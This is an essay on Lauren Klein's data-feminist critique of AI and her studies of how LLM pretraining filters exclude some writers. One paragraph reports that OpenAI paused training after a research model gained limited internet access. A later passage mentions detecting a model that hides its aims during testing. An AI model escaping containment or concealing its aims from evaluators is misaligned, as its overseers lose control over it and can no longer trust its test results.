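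The method gets harder to apply as models get larger. An activist group can help design a classifier, but it can't pretrain an LLM. Klein discusses elsewhere whether scholars need models of that size. One partial solution is to consult people before building anything. The computer scientist Maria Antoniak and colleagues surveyed pregnant people and healthcare providers about a possible chatbot and produced a set of values to guide later work. Klein and D'Ignazio concede that participation can also be tokenistic, or come too late to affect the design.

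### Labour, military use and two further principles

On labour, the 2024 paper cites workers in Kenya who screened potentially offensive responses for ChatGPT. Klein and D'Ignazio connect this outsourcing to older colonial patterns, in which rich countries took resources and labour from poor ones as cheaply as they could. On context, they discuss military funding and customers, citing Google's work on making drone strikes more accurate and Israel's use of AI in Gaza, a context they call genocidal. They add that topic modeling began because a government wanted to monitor the world's newswires. Klein used the same method to help historians explore abolitionist newspapers, so a technique's military origin doesn't determine what people can do with it later, and the argument from present use is much stronger.

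The weakest part of the history in "Data Feminism for AI" is its suggestion that, as data science and computer science became more inclusive, a group of mostly white men pulled away to re-establish AI as a new elite. AI had been a research field for decades by then, and the paper offers little evidence that exclusion explains its revival.

Klein and D'Ignazio also propose two possible new principles, the first about the environment. They cite Google's use of 5.6 billion gallons of water in a year, up 20%, though this figure covers the whole company and not only AI. Their feminist argument is that elite users in the Global North get most of the benefit of AI, while people in the Global South, especially women, bear more of the damage from climate change. They look to Indigenous feminists in Latin America, who treat body and land as one connected system.

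The second is about consent. The obvious case is deepfake pornography, which uses women's images without permission, and Klein and D'Ignazio extend the idea to the blogs, artwork and family photos that companies put in training data. Planned Parenthood's model of sexual consent requires it to be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Reversibility would be hardest for an LLM, because deleting a blog post from the dataset doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it. Klein and D'Ignazio know that other feminists find consent too individual an idea, and they suggest a collective version, but they don't work out who could consent on behalf of a group.

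### Future harm and "status quo machines"

*The Power Chapter* already took a position on AI risk in 2020, citing the social scientist Kate Crawford's argument that the biggest threat was that AI systems would hard-code sexism and racism into digital infrastructure, not that they would become smarter than humans.

In their 2024 paper, Klein and D'Ignazio contrast two groups of people who warn about AI. Those in positions of power, who represent dominant social groups, warn of "future hypothetical harm", such as AI robots developing nuclear weapons and other questions of moral "alignment". Researchers with equal technical expertise, who also have lived experience as women, queer people or people of colour, call attention to harm that AI is doing now. Klein and D'Ignazio criticise the imbalance in whose warnings get heard, without claiming that the future harms are impossible.

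The word "hypothetical" is now out of date. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Developers now have to deal with failures of containment as they happen. The incident doesn't prove that a catastrophe is coming, and it has no bearing on whether a tenant-screening score is fair. But the social position of the people giving a warning was never good evidence of whether it is true.

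The two camps also want some of the same things. Klein and D'Ignazio call for "preventative evaluation", meaning testing systems before anyone uses them, and people who worry about losing control of AI ask for that too.

Their other broad claim is that both predictive and generative AI are "status quo machines", excellent at reproducing existing conditions. They give three reasons. Large models need so much data that they leave no room for small, careful collections. The data come from an unequal past. And the models generate output from the centre of a probability distribution, while feminists think we learn more from the outliers.

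This is wrong as a statement about everything AI can produce. Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026) that a team of Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, had proved one case of a set of 1980s predictions in number theory. The agents had no existing proof to reproduce. Models don't have to pick the most typical output, and developers can train them to prefer answers that work.

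Mathematics is an unusually favorable case, though, because a computer can check a proof, and tenant screening has no similar check. If courts have evicted some people unfairly, a model that predicts evictions will repeat the unfairness, and a more capable model will repeat it more accurately. So the claim still holds for systems that learn to predict from an unjust record. Klein and D'Ignazio also suggest that people could treat a biased output as a sign of where to intervene, just as scientists build climate models so that people will act to change the forecast.

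Neither the pause nor the proof refutes what they say about labour or war. We can't tell from a model's skill at number theory whether the people who labelled its data were paid decently, or whether an army should use AI to choose targets.

### Uptake and criticism

Researchers have used the framework well outside literary studies. *Come to us first* (2024), a study of partnerships that use AI for social good, builds on it to argue that community organizations should help lead such projects. It also lists earlier uses of the framework in disaster relief, textile design and COVID-19 data. Data-Pop Alliance's *The Data Feminism Series* included a working session on the framework at GIZ, the German development agency. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) used three of the framework's principles, on labour, context and pluralism, to guide workshops on data annotation, the labelling of data for AI.

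*Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), a literature review, calls data feminism a very strong foundation for thinking about how historical discrimination gets into data, and recommends applying its insight more widely. This shows that people find the vocabulary useful, but testing whether the principles improve a project would require comparing projects that follow them with similar ones that don't.

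The most pointed criticism comes from Klein's own field. LaTeX Ninja's *Why the Digital Humanities Haven't Embraced Data Feminism* (May 2026), a blog post by the Berlin digital humanist Sarah Lang, recalls that the book at first seemed a perfect match for the field. People cited it and assigned it in courses, but the excitement faded and conversation moved to the "gender data gap", which Lang considers much narrower but perhaps more concrete. According to Digital Humanities Now's summary, the post calls on the field to apply the book's principles in everyday research decisions, which is more urgent now that machine learning shapes so much of its work.

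Lang had been making a similar case for some time. *Data Feminism as a Challenge for Digital Humanities?* (Borek, Suárez Cronauer and colleagues, 2023), a post she co-wrote, found that the approach was not well established in the German-speaking field and that concrete guidelines were especially lacking. They noted, for example, that several widely used formats for cultural data often let a cataloguer record only a binary gender, with no way to note that it is uncertain or that someone else assigned it. In a later talk, Lang (2025) called it naive to assume that good people will know how to act ethically, since this takes skills and tools.

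The 2026 post gives one well-placed person's impression and shares an author with the 2023 post, so the two are not independent evidence. There is some contrary evidence, such as Anna Villarica's teaching case on a digital humanities training site. But Lang grants that people teach the book, and the complaint is about what happens afterwards, when they plan their own projects.

D'Ignazio and Klein answered some objections in advance by writing in the book that they were two straight, white women in the United States, that their focus on race and gender reflected this location, and that readers who found their own perspectives missing should treat the gaps as openings for conversation. This doesn't answer Lang's criticism, because they also promised data scientists "concrete steps to action". The 2024 paper adds more principles and examples, but not the kind of procedure Lang wants. The advice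 for designers at the end of each chapter of *Data by Design* comes closest to a reply, though Klein had drafted that book before Lang's post appeared. A guide that works through twenty surveys and explains why each does or doesn't ask about gender would help the next person who designs one, even though no checklist could settle the question for a particular survey.

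## Research on large language models

Klein's first question about LLMs was whether humanities scholars should use them at all. She took it up at a roundtable on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues warned about the bias, energy use and size of language models. Gebru and her co-author Margaret Mitchell lost their jobs at Google in the dispute over the paper. *Announcing Issue 3 of Startwords*, from the Center for Digital Humanities at Princeton, introduces the resulting essays by Klein, Gimena del Rio Riande and Ted Underwood.

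In August 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, Klein asked in *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?* whether these models were too big and too "ethically, environmentally, and epistemologically compromised" for humanists to accept. In *Data Feminism*, she and D'Ignazio had described projects in which the affected communities lead the work, manage the money and own the data. Klein found it hard to see how an LLM could meet that standard. A company would be unlikely to let outsiders control a budget large enough to cover a model's true cost, and a community would struggle to govern all the text that training requires.

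Klein said she had no definitive answer but offered three assertions: nothing lies outside unequal power, every technology is bound up with it, and refusal can be productive. One of her examples of refusal is Joy Buolamwini, who responded to bias in facial-analysis software by calling for a ban on face recognition rather than better training data, because more accurate software would help the police watch Black and brown people. Another is the team behind ml5.js, a machine-learning library, who removed a sample language model after finding racist language in it, even though this left the library broken until they trained another.

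The assertions about power aren't enough to justify refusing LLMs, because they apply equally to tools that Klein accepts. She points out that HathiTrust, a huge digital library, reflects what a few research libraries chose to collect, and scholars still use it. Refusing LLMs in particular requires a reason to think they are worse, and the reason Klein gives is their scale. Her next step was to study how developers choose the text used to train LLMs.

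### Whose websites the filters remove

Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discard whatever they consider poor. In one common method, they choose texts they regard as good, such as Wikipedia articles, and train a small program to tell these from random web pages. They then use the program to score every new page, so "quality" means little more than resemblance to the chosen texts.

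*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), which Klein wrote with six others, tested how such filters affect different people's writing. Web pages seldom come with information about who wrote them, so the team looked for sites with an "about me" or "about us" page and found 10.3 million. From these self-descriptions they extracted each site's topic, its likely country, and whether it belonged to a person or an organization. For individuals they also extracted roles, such as teacher or quilter. They left out race and gender, which people state less often and which a program could easily get wrong.

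The team then took another page at random from each site and ran it through ten filters, six for quality and four for whether the text was in English. Where a filter gave scores, they tried removing roughly the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and, separately, keeping only the top 10%. A filter that treated all roles alike would remove about 10% of each role's pages in the first case and keep about 10% in the second, but the quality filters' results were far from this.

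| Texts the filter treats as good | Role kept most often (top 10% stay) | Role removed most often (bottom 10% go) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, as for GPT-3 | Correspondent, 38% | Home inspector, 33% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developer, 43% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites, as for LLaMA | Correspondent, 32% | Quilter, 25% |
| Wikipedia | Laureate, 35% | Wedding planner, 21% |

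A home inspector's page may be well written but not look much like an encyclopedia or the pages people share on Reddit. Lucy and colleagues found that topic usually affected the quality scores more than geography or the type of owner did. Pages from people in less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower.

The filters did not always favour the powerful. Nearly every filter removed organizations' pages more often than individuals', though the team had expected the opposite because organizations can pay editors. One set of rules, from DeepMind's Gopher model, removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores.

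One of the English filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Sometimes it misclassified names of products, people or places as another language. In other cases the page mixed English with another language, such as Chinese, and the filter classified the page as a whole. A developer could fix part of this by checking each paragraph separately.

*AboutMe* shows what filters remove from the data, but the team didn't train any LLMs, so it doesn't show how the removal affects a chatbot's answers. The team also tested each filter alone, whereas developers combine several. Removal isn't always bad for the writer, since, as the team acknowledges, some people would rather not have their writing in an LLM's training data.

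### Later evidence on filtering

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined race, which *AboutMe* had left out. The study looked for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in 12 open pretraining datasets. In one widely used dataset, it made up only 0.007% of documents. The team also tested 16 filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good text, so a Wikipedia-based filter doesn't disadvantage every group.

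These counts are rough, because Deas and colleagues used a program to find the texts and human readers often disagreed with its results. Many of the documents were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The team also found that most filters favoured transcripts of ordinary conversation over tweets or song lyrics. Such transcripts are rare online, so the texts developers collect may matter more than how they filter them.

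Many developers now use filters that score how educational a page is. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had an LLM rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. About 5 to 7% of the documents went from rejected to accepted, depending on the filter, and average scores rose in all 26 subject areas they tested. This is better evidence about style than *AboutMe* could provide, because a game developer's page and a quilter's differ in subject as well as prose.

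Quality filters don't reliably remove harmful text either. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that most of the toxic content in its sample remained after quality filtering. The survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites *AboutMe* for the claim that filters often "systematically exclude both communities and discursive topics". That is somewhat overstated, since even the filter that removed the largest share of home inspectors' pages kept two thirds of them when it removed the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages. But the basic finding that quality filters select partly for subject and style has held up well.

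### Power in sentences and in datasets

In 2023, Maria Antoniak, Anjalie Field and colleagues, including Klein, released Riveter, a tool that measures how a text portrays people. It uses lists of verbs that researchers have scored for power, agency and sentiment. In "Jefferson summoned Hemings", for example, the verb gives Jefferson the power. Adding up the scores across thousands of sentences can show who usually acts and who is acted upon. Riveter spares humanities scholars most of the programming, but they still have to check that a verb meant the same thing in 1800 as it does in the list.

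*The Power of Absence* (2024), which Klein co-wrote, is about absences that no tool can count. Sherman and colleagues describe archives as early datasets. Jefferson, for instance, designed a copying machine and chose which of his letters to copy and preserve. They want designers to ask why something is absent before trying to correct the output. They also argue that some absences can't be fixed. Whatever James Hemings never wrote down can't be recovered, though a developer could easily restore the home inspectors' pages.

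### Eight provocations

Klein, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, set out what eight humanities and computing researchers think AI developers are missing. They took the format from danah boyd and Kate Crawford's 2012 essay on big data, and revised the paper in January 2026. Its claims are:

1. **Models make words, but people make meaning:** readers can find meaning in a text even when nobody intended it, which is why fluent output seems to come from someone who knows something.
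2. **Generative AI requires an expanded definition of culture:** the word covers both a group of people and the things they make, and researchers should say which they mean.
3. **Generative AI can never be representative:** every dataset has gaps and a point of view.
4. **Bigger models are not always better models:** a small one may suit the task.
5. **Not all training data is equivalent:** a text's origin and genre matter as well as its effect on test scores.
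6. **Openness is not an easy fix:** fan fiction writers, for example, may post stories publicly and still expect some privacy.
7. **Limited access to compute enables corporate capture:** whoever owns the computing power sets the agenda.
8. **AI universalism creates narrow human subjects:** treating one kind of person as the standard human leaves most people out.

The third claim draws most on work on archives. Klein and her colleagues treat gaps in training data as a form of archival silence. They recommend the methods of historians of slavery, including co-author Jessica Marie Johnson, who uses the database term "null value" to mark the place of people whose stories nobody can recover. Klein and her colleagues advise AI researchers to describe the perspectives in the dataset they have instead of seeking a "representative" one.

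In statistics, a sample is representative of a defined population, and pollsters can get reasonably close for American voters. Nobody can define the population for all of human culture or sample people who have died, so the claim is right about LLMs. Still, a developer could use it as an excuse to stop trying to make training data more representative. No one can say what the correct share of African American Language would be, but it is surely more than 0.007%.

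### Bigger models and general intelligence

For the fourth claim, which is partly technical, Klein and colleagues cite studies in which more data and computing power did not make models more accurate. They also object to the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Feminist philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century that nobody's knowledge is complete, and the eight authors conclude from this that a universal source of intelligence is a doubtful goal. They advise researchers to ask first whether a small model would do the job better and, if so, to involve experts in the subject.

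Later results count against this argument. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model, scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced the test in early 2025, they reported a best score of 8%. In slides for her 2025 talk *Why AI Needs the Humanities*, Klein quoted Theodore Kim's remark in the Los Angeles Times that chatbots do not reveal insights into the laws of the physical universe. That is no longer safe to say, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

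The philosophical point doesn't rule out AGI either. A system could match human experts in every field without complete knowledge, because the experts don't have it. The authors also have an objection that test scores can't answer, however capable the model. They see AGI as the latest version of European universalism, which presented one idea of the human as everyone's while denying full humanity to Black people. Their objection concerns who decides what counts as intelligence and what they want it for.

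A high exam score also doesn't show that a model is useful for history. Exam questions have answers that someone can mark, but a historian might want to know what an American reader in 1850 would have found plausible. A model trained on today's web has learned how the Civil War ended and what people later thought of it, and adding more modern text won't remove that knowledge. A model trained only on writing from before the war would be worse at almost everything else, but it would suit this question because its training text doesn't include the outcome.

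Klein and colleagues give three examples of such specialized work:

- Giselle Gonzalez Garcia and Christian Weilbach customized an LLM for research on Irish migration.
- Miguel Escobar Varela is adapting a model called SEA-LION to transcribe a century of Malay-language newspapers.
- Ted Underwood and collaborators are training a model from scratch on nineteenth-century English writing, so that they can run counterfactual experiments on the past.

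Only Underwood's group is training a model from scratch. The other two projects adapt models that others have trained, so small models often depend on larger ones. Historical models have another problem, which Klein raised in 2022. To get enough text, the makers of one such model, MacBERTh, used writing from 1450 to 1950, a span no literary scholar would treat as one period. A shorter span would give the model less text to learn from.

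### Who controls the computing power

The eight authors also discuss corporate capture, a theme that Klein and D'Ignazio developed in "Data Feminism for AI". They argue that AI's recent growth has come from concentrated resources, not new insights, and that the change behind it is "almost purely quantitative". In their view, universities and even governments can't keep up, while the cost of each small improvement grows exponentially.

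This is in tension with their claim that bigger isn't always better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), credits better algorithms with most of the growth in capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had usually estimated. So the provocation about bigger models has some support, and recent progress has not been "almost purely quantitative".

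But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers also need computers to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26. A model that took a tenth as many operations would still occupy 800 such chips for a year, and few English departments have that many.

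Better algorithms lower the cost of building a model with a given level of ability. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a university might be able to afford next year what only a company can afford now, though by then the company will have a better model. Using the best models is already fairly cheap. Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens, or pieces of words, that a customer puts into Fable 5.2, which is enough for several long novels. A scholar who pays for this can use the model but has no say over what went into making it.

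The companies also control much of the information about their models. Kaplan published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training) only after OpenAI's chief scientist released a similar one the month before. Kaplan notes that labs rarely share such data. This is good evidence for capture, since outsiders can't easily check claims about progress when the companies making that progress own the main measurements.

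The provocation therefore holds without the history its authors attached to it. Their advice is less useful. They ask researchers to identify their own role in "this larger mechanism of capitalism" and work toward futures that benefit more than the very rich, but a doctoral student who agreed would still not know what to do about the lack of chips. In the paper's more practical conclusion, they ask technical researchers to include humanities scholars from the start of a project, credit them as co-authors, and write their time, students and staff into grants.

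### Ethics beyond philosophy

Klein and her seven co-authors also complain that when computer scientists want expertise from the humanities, they usually turn to philosophers. They cite a review that classed 11% of papers at FAccT as philosophy, the only humanities discipline common enough to have its own category. They think analytic philosophy appeals to engineers because it generalizes and isolates variables, which makes social problems look as if they have technical fixes. They conclude that "ethics" and "humanities" are not equivalent, and that researchers also need other humanistic approaches to consider a framework such as "alignment" fully.

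Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The complaint is fair where the difficulty is deciding whose intentions to follow and what they are. Researchers on "cultural alignment", for example, often treat a culture as a country or a language, and an anthropologist or a literary scholar could tell them how much that misses. It is less clear how a historian could help detect a model that hides its aims during testing. The authors also rely a good deal on philosophers themselves, including Charles Mills on race and Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò on elite capture, so their objection is really to one style of philosophy, as they partly admit.

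### Perlow's doubts about defensive humanists

Seth Perlow, who teaches English at Georgetown University, thinks many humanists have reacted to LLMs too defensively. Perlow's essay in the journal *PMLA*, *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses*, begins with friends who concede that LLMs can write poems but insist that the poems lack something essential. The essay doesn't mention Klein, but it criticizes "Stochastic Parrots", the paper behind Klein's 2022 essay, for comparing the energy needed to train a model with that of a flight across America, and asks whether the paper's authors know how many tens of thousands of flights cross the continent every day.

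Perlow also cites the economist Akhil Rao's estimate that producing a quarter-pounder takes about as much water as 17,000 ChatGPT queries, and adds that underpaid moderation work supported social media long before it supported LLMs. Perlow considers environmental and labour politics urgent but sees no special connection between them and AI. Perlow is more worried about deepfake pornography and propaganda tailored to individual readers, because these are new kinds of harm that the technology makes possible.

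The point about scale is useful because *Provocations* calls AI's environmental and human harm "devastating" without comparing it with that of anything else. But Rao's figures date from January 2024 and count single queries. Fable 5.2 spent 30 hours formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the comparison with hamburgers would have to be recalculated for a task like that. A labour problem also matters no less because social media companies had it first. Klein and D'Ignazio also stress the continuity with older exploitation, which they think makes the problem worse.

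Perlow and Klein's group are closer on copyright than one might expect. Perlow finds it odd that people on the left who once defended music piracy now want to enforce intellectual property against AI companies. Klein and colleagues don't share the reflex that Perlow objects to. They say that writers and artists should keep control of their work and get fair pay, but also that if a culture's writing stays out of a model, future scholars can't use the model to study that culture.

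### Training a historical model in class

Klein will pilot a class at Emory in which data science students make some of these decisions themselves as they train a historical language model. Emory News reports that the class is about the human choices involved in developing AI, but doesn't specify the historical period or the training texts.

The students will probably run into the problems Klein studies early on. Digitized newspapers, for example, are full of scanning errors. In 2019 Klein, Sandeep Soni and Jacob Eisenstein published a method for repairing misplaced spaces between words, which caught 77% of them with a false positive rate below 1%. If the students use an off-the-shelf quality filter, it may reject old prose because it doesn't resemble Wikipedia. If they write their own, they will have to decide what counts as good writing from the period and whether to include newspapers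 with few readers, such as the *Provincial Freeman*.
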